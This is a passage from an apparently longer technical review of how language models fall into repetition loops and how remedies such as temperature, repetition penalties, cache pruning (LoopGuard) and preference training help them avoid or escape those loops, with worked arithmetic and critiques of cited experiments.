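A remedy can make runs less likely to enter a basin or more likely to escape it. In the earlier three-state example with an inescapable loop, halving the risk of entry from 0.002 to 0.001 per sentence lowers the share of captured runs from 1/6 to 1/11, but a looping run still can't escape. Giving looping runs a 5% chance per sentence of returning to work leaves the risk of entry unchanged, but it removes the basin because no state has a capture probability above 0.9 any more. Either kind of remedy can lower the loop rate on fresh prompts, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to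 start runs from text that is already looping.

### Pushing a settled run

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, an April 2026 preprint by Pawel Kaplanski, reports the most systematic disturbance experiments. Kaplanski had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, continue a text for 30 steps, appending each output to the text. At step 15, he inserted between 5 and 400 tokens from the late steps of another run with a different starting text. Each disturbed run was paired with two undisturbed runs, A and B, from the same starting text. An embedding model turned the last 4,000 characters of the text at each step into a vector, and a clustering program sorted the vectors into 12 groups.

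Kaplanski distinguishes three measures:

- Raw switching is the share of disturbed runs that end in a different cluster from twin A.
- The stochastic floor is the share of undisturbed pairs, A and B, that end in different clusters through random sampling alone.
- Lasting escape is the share of disturbed runs that change cluster at the insertion and are outside their original cluster at the end. A stricter version requires them to end in the same cluster they entered at the insertion.

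The table shows the results for 200 runs per dose when the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters.

| Tokens inserted | Raw switching | Percentage points above the floor (34.7%) | Lasting escape, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

The 67% figure overstates how many runs the 400 inserted tokens redirect, because about half that much switching occurs without any disturbance, and few runs stay in the cluster the insertion pushed them into.

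The paper puts the looser version of lasting escape at about 36% for 400 tokens, but its own counts give 28%. Only 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the insertion. Of these, 32 stayed in the new cluster, 13 returned to the old one and 24 ended elsewhere, so 56 runs left the old cluster and did not return. A different clustering program gives up to 41% even for the strict version. All these figures are below one half, so by this measure 400 tokens were not enough to overcome the basin's depth.

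The content of the inserted text mattered as well as its length. Off-topic encyclopedia-style text moved runs out of the basin no more often than chance. A basin's depth in tokens therefore applies only to a particular kind of inserted text.

### When the loop keeps its whole history

When the loop kept all its text, lasting escape reached 50% with insertions of about 400 tokens and 75–80% with insertions of 1,500 tokens or more. Kaplanski explains that the 12,000-character limit soon removes the inserted text, after which the run drifts back. This explanation doesn't fit the paper's other figures for 400-token insertions. The text grew by roughly 650 characters per step, so the 14 steps after the insertion added about 9,100 characters. The insertion was about 1,600 characters long, so it would still have been within the limit at the end, and most of the removed text was from before the insertion.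 The memory rule clearly affected the result, but the reason is still unknown.

The 75–80% figure probably also overstates the effect of the insertion. An insertion of more than about 1,000 tokens fills the 4,000-character window, so the first vector after it describes only the inserted text. Unsurprisingly, about 96% of runs changed cluster then. The figure therefore mostly measures how many runs were outside their original cluster 14 steps later, and it doesn't subtract the share that would have left without an insertion.

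At high doses, the strict version fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rose to 41% at 3,000. After another 50 steps, the three figures were 53%, 46% and 46%, so much of the dip was due to when it was measured.

When the program filled the same doses by repeating one passage instead of joining several different ones, the rate of lasting escape was 54–58%, compared with 74–79% for the varied text. Kaplanski suggests that repeated content gives the model a clearer signal to recover from. Alternatively, several passages from different runs may contain more material that leads away from the original topic. In either case, a large block of repeated text didn't trap this model at a temperature of 0.8.

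### Overwriting the state

In some of the loops, each new output replaced the earlier text, for example by paraphrasing it. Almost any insertion seemed to move these runs, because the program put the inserted text in place of the model's output and it became the entire state. The procedure itself guaranteed the move, so the result doesn't show how hard the first basin was to leave.

Kaplanski therefore also showed the model the inserted text for one step but kept the model's own output as the next state. Switching fell to between 12% and 32%. In loops that append each output, the gap between the two procedures was 14 to 34 percentage points instead of 60 to 80, because both procedures left the old text in place.

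These clusters describe a text's topic and style, so a run that stays in one is not necessarily in error and may be continuing a good essay. The results measure how firmly one small model keeps to its current course, so they don't show how deep the basins are for repetition loops or circular reasoning.

The design would carry over if the experimenter replaced the clusters with a test for degeneration. The experimenter would start runs from text that is already looping and measure success as the share of runs that are sound at the end of the budget, minus the share that recover undisturbed. For repetition, the closest existing result is from Lee and colleagues, who changed two tokens at loop onset and freed about three in five greedy runs. This shows that many loops are easy to leave when they begin. Repeating the experiment after five, ten and twenty cycles would show whether they become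 harder to leave.

### Raising the temperature

Pipis and colleagues note that most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops. To see what this does, take the earlier example of a model that repeats itself with probability 0.3 and gives each of five rival steps a probability of 0.14. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of repeating is

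0.3² / (0.3² + 5 × 0.14²) = 0.09 / 0.188 = 0.48

| Temperature | Probability of repeating | Probability of the right step | Chance of ten repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.06% |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 12% |

The last column assumes that repeating doesn't make further repeats more likely, which it usually does.

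Raising the temperature makes long runs of repeats rare but hardly helps the model find the right step. Even at infinite temperature, the right step would have a probability of only 1/6, because all six options would be equally likely. A model that had learned the task properly would give it 0.7.

Pipis and colleagues measured how many extra tokens a model needs when it relies on randomness to escape loops, using a maze task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, the trained model needed 105.5 tokens on average, while a perfect learner would need 24.8. In the maze without a hard turn, where the model's errors were small, the figures were 44.7 and 27.7. Randomness thus adds fairly few tokens when errors are small but many when they are large. When the training walks never explored a wrong path, a higher temperature shortened the loops but left accuracy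 near chance.

The same pattern appeared in the letter-pairs problem, on which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. The researchers sampled 50 continuations of 2,000 tokens from the text just before the final loop and had GPT-5 check whether each contained one of the key insights. At T = 0.7, 1 of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 for the teacher, QwQ-32B. At T = 1, the counts were 8 and 32. Raising the temperature helped the student, but most of the gap between the models remained.

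Temperature also affects established loops. If each token in the loop has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the rest, raising T from 1 to 1.5 lowers the 0.99 to about 0.955, and the chance of reproducing a 25-token cycle exactly falls from 78% to 32%. A changed word may not be enough to end the repetition, however, since Mahaut and Franzon found that natural loops usually turned into other loops under sampling.

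A higher temperature therefore makes a model less likely to enter a basin and makes a basin easier to leave. It can remove a basin in the formal sense, because the definition includes the decoding rule and there may be no state that exceeds the threshold under the new rule. But the model's errors remain, and the basin returns with greedy decoding. Too much randomness also causes other failures, such as the nonsense that GPT-2 wrote and the invented answers that replaced repeats in Pythia's lists.

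### Penalising repeated tokens

A repetition penalty acts more selectively by lowering the logits of tokens that already occur in the text. In a common form, the new logit of token i is

zᵢ′ = zᵢ − αnᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of earlier occurrences and α sets the strength. Suppose that a loop token has a probability of 0.99 and an unused alternative has 0.01. The loop token's logit is higher by log 99, or about 4.6. With α = 0.5, ten occurrences cost it 5 points, and the alternative becomes the likelier token.

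A penalty that grows with every cycle must eventually break any exact loop, even under greedy decoding, because the logits are bounded and self-reinforcement can give a token only a limited lead over the others. In this sense, the penalty removes the basins of exact loops.

The drawback is that the formula penalizes ordinary repetition in the same way as a loop. In a text of 1,000 tokens, "the" may occur 50 times, which lowers its score by 25 points at α = 0.5 and practically bans it. A weaker penalty can still spoil correct repetition. Suppose a model is writing out the decimals of 1/7. It gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9999 and the remaining 0.0001 to a digit that never occurs in the answer, so the correct digit leads by 9.2 points. At α = 0.1, the penalty on the correct digit exceeds this lead after 93 cycles, and a greedy run writes the wrong digit even though the model is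 almost certain of the right one.

Operators can limit the damage by counting only recent tokens or by subtracting a fixed amount no matter how often a token has occurred. Subtracting a fixed amount no longer guarantees escape. For example, subtracting 1 point from the score of the loop token above lowers its probability only from 0.99 to 0.97. Duan and colleagues used a mild penalty for the open models in their loop tests, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still looped on 62% of the tasks. They didn't run the same tests without the penalty, so we can't tell how many loops it prevented.

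Penalties also apply only to wording, so a model that has to avoid its earlier phrases may keep making the same point with synonyms. A program that counts repeated phrases would record this as an escape, even though the reasoning still repeats itself.

### Switching off repetition features

Yao and colleagues report that turning down repetition features reduced repetition, but their preferred measure makes it hard to tell whether runs escaped loops. The measure is based on single tokens and rises with the share of tokens that occur more than once. With equal weights and words counted as tokens, "the cat sat and the cat ran" scores 4/7, or 57%, though nothing is wrong with it. A lower score could mean that loops ended, or only that the model reused fewer common words.

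If the feature is off from the first token, the loop rate could fall because fewer runs enter a loop, rather than because more escape. Hiraoka and Inui tested escape more directly by switching off their repetition neurons only after repetition had begun. Most loops persisted, so the intervention made escape easier but did not remove the basin. To compare features with neurons, researchers could switch each off after a loop has repeated a fixed number of times and count the runs that end in sound text.

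### Cutting the loop out of memory

LoopGuard, the system developed by Xu, Wu and colleagues, overwrites part of the state. Once its detector finds a persistent loop, the system rebuilds the cache of keys and values from three parts:

1. The first tokens of the text, so that the model can still see its instructions.
2. An evenly spaced sample of tokens from the older text.
3. A selection of recent tokens, without the blocks that the detector identified as repeated.

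The model then continues as if most of the loop had never occurred, although the repeated passage remains in the output the user sees. After each intervention, the system must wait before acting again. If the loop soon returns, the system keeps even less of the recent text.

In its developers' own tests, LoopGuard reduced the share of looping runs by more than 90 percentage points. The test prompts caused loops in almost every run without LoopGuard. All runs used greedy decoding, so the improvement can't be due to random sampling.

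This result is good evidence that the repeated text helps keep the model in the loop. The prompt that first led to the loop was still in the cache, yet the run usually didn't end in a loop again. But the system also removed much of the older text, so the repeated blocks may not have been the only text keeping the model in the loop. A control that deletes the same number of tokens elsewhere but leaves the loop intact would separate the two effects.

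These tests don't count a run as a loop if it stops early or produces varied nonsense, so a low loop rate doesn't show that the model completed its task. Thinning out the older text could also cause errors, such as losing part of a name when the model is extracting names from news articles. LoopGuard acts only after a loop has begun, so it makes escape much easier but doesn't lower the risk of entry. It doesn't change the model, which will loop again if someone switches the system off.

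### Training a model not to loop

A change to the weights can, in principle, remove a basin for every later run. The oldest method still in use as a comparison is unlikelihood training, which dates from 2019. Ordinary training rewards a high probability for the correct next token. Unlikelihood training adds a cost for probability given to tokens that have already occurred:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

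The sum covers the earlier tokens c, except the correct one. Such a token adds 2.3α to the loss if its probability is 0.9, but only 0.1α if its probability is 0.1. The method should lower the risk of both entering a loop and staying in it. Lee and colleagues criticize it for training the model on what to avoid but not on what to write instead. They report that such methods often make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

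*FOCUS* and *RePAIR* are training methods for models that have had parts removed by pruning. FOCUS trains the pruned model to imitate the original and is meant to stop it from giving probability to tokens that were unlikely under the original. The model should then enter loops less often. RePAIR takes a looping text, goes back to where the loop began and generates a continuation that doesn't loop. It then trains the model to prefer that continuation by a set margin, which should make it easier for the model to leave a loop at the start.

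The alternative must become likely enough for the sampler to include it. In the earlier 25-token cycle, where each token has a probability of 0.92, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 never leaves the loop. If training lowers the 0.92 to 0.85 and gives one alternative 0.07, the nucleus contains both. The chance of staying in the loop is then 0.85/0.92, or about 92%, per token, and the chance of completing another exact cycle is about 14%. A small shift in probability can thus remove a basin if it brings an alternative into the nucleus. Lee and colleagues report that both methods reduce repetition with only a small loss in predicting ordinary text.

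A more recent approach uses loops as examples of what a model should not do. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, applied it to models that transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. They first trained the models on correct transcriptions. They then used direct preference optimization, which compares a preferred output with a rejected one for the same input, and chose looping transcriptions as the rejected outputs. The loss for each pair is

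loss = −log σ(β [log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(loop)/π₀(loop))])

Here π is an output's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under a fixed copy saved before this stage, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At first π equals π₀ and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 1 and the good output becomes twice as likely while the loop becomes half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

Cardoso and colleagues report that this stage cut the rate of degenerate outputs by up to 87.6% in relative terms while preserving or improving transcription quality. The final rates were 0.40% for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.20% for the one with 3 billion. Low rates matter because a looping request occupies memory and slows others running beside it. In some cases, one such request nearly doubled the computing time for a set of requests.

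The rates are good evidence that fewer runs enter a loop or stay in one, but they don't separate the two effects. The loss sums the log-probabilities of all tokens in the rejected output, and the direct push on each token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token at loop onset with p = 0.3 therefore gets a push 70 times as strong as a token deep in the loop with p = 0.99. But a long loop contains thousands of these high-probability tokens, and their small pushes may add up to more. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model mainly learns to avoid loops or to leave them. Giving the trained model pages with transcriptions that already loop would answer that, and would also show whether a basin remains that the model's own runs now rarely reach.

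Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own runs, doesn't automatically prevent loops. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning added, and the two models looped about equally often in tests by Pipis and colleagues. One likely reason is that the training aimed at correct answers and not specifically at fewer loops.

To reduce the errors that lead to repetition, Pipis and colleagues propose that developers find the steps in a teacher's text that the student predicts badly and add short hints before training on them. In the example with five rival steps, a hint that let the student rule out three of them would stop greedy decoding from choosing the repeat. Hints would keep the model from entering the basin by making the hard step easier to learn, but the researchers have not tested them. Their closest result is that training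 on maze walks that favoured unvisited paths reduced looping at low temperatures.
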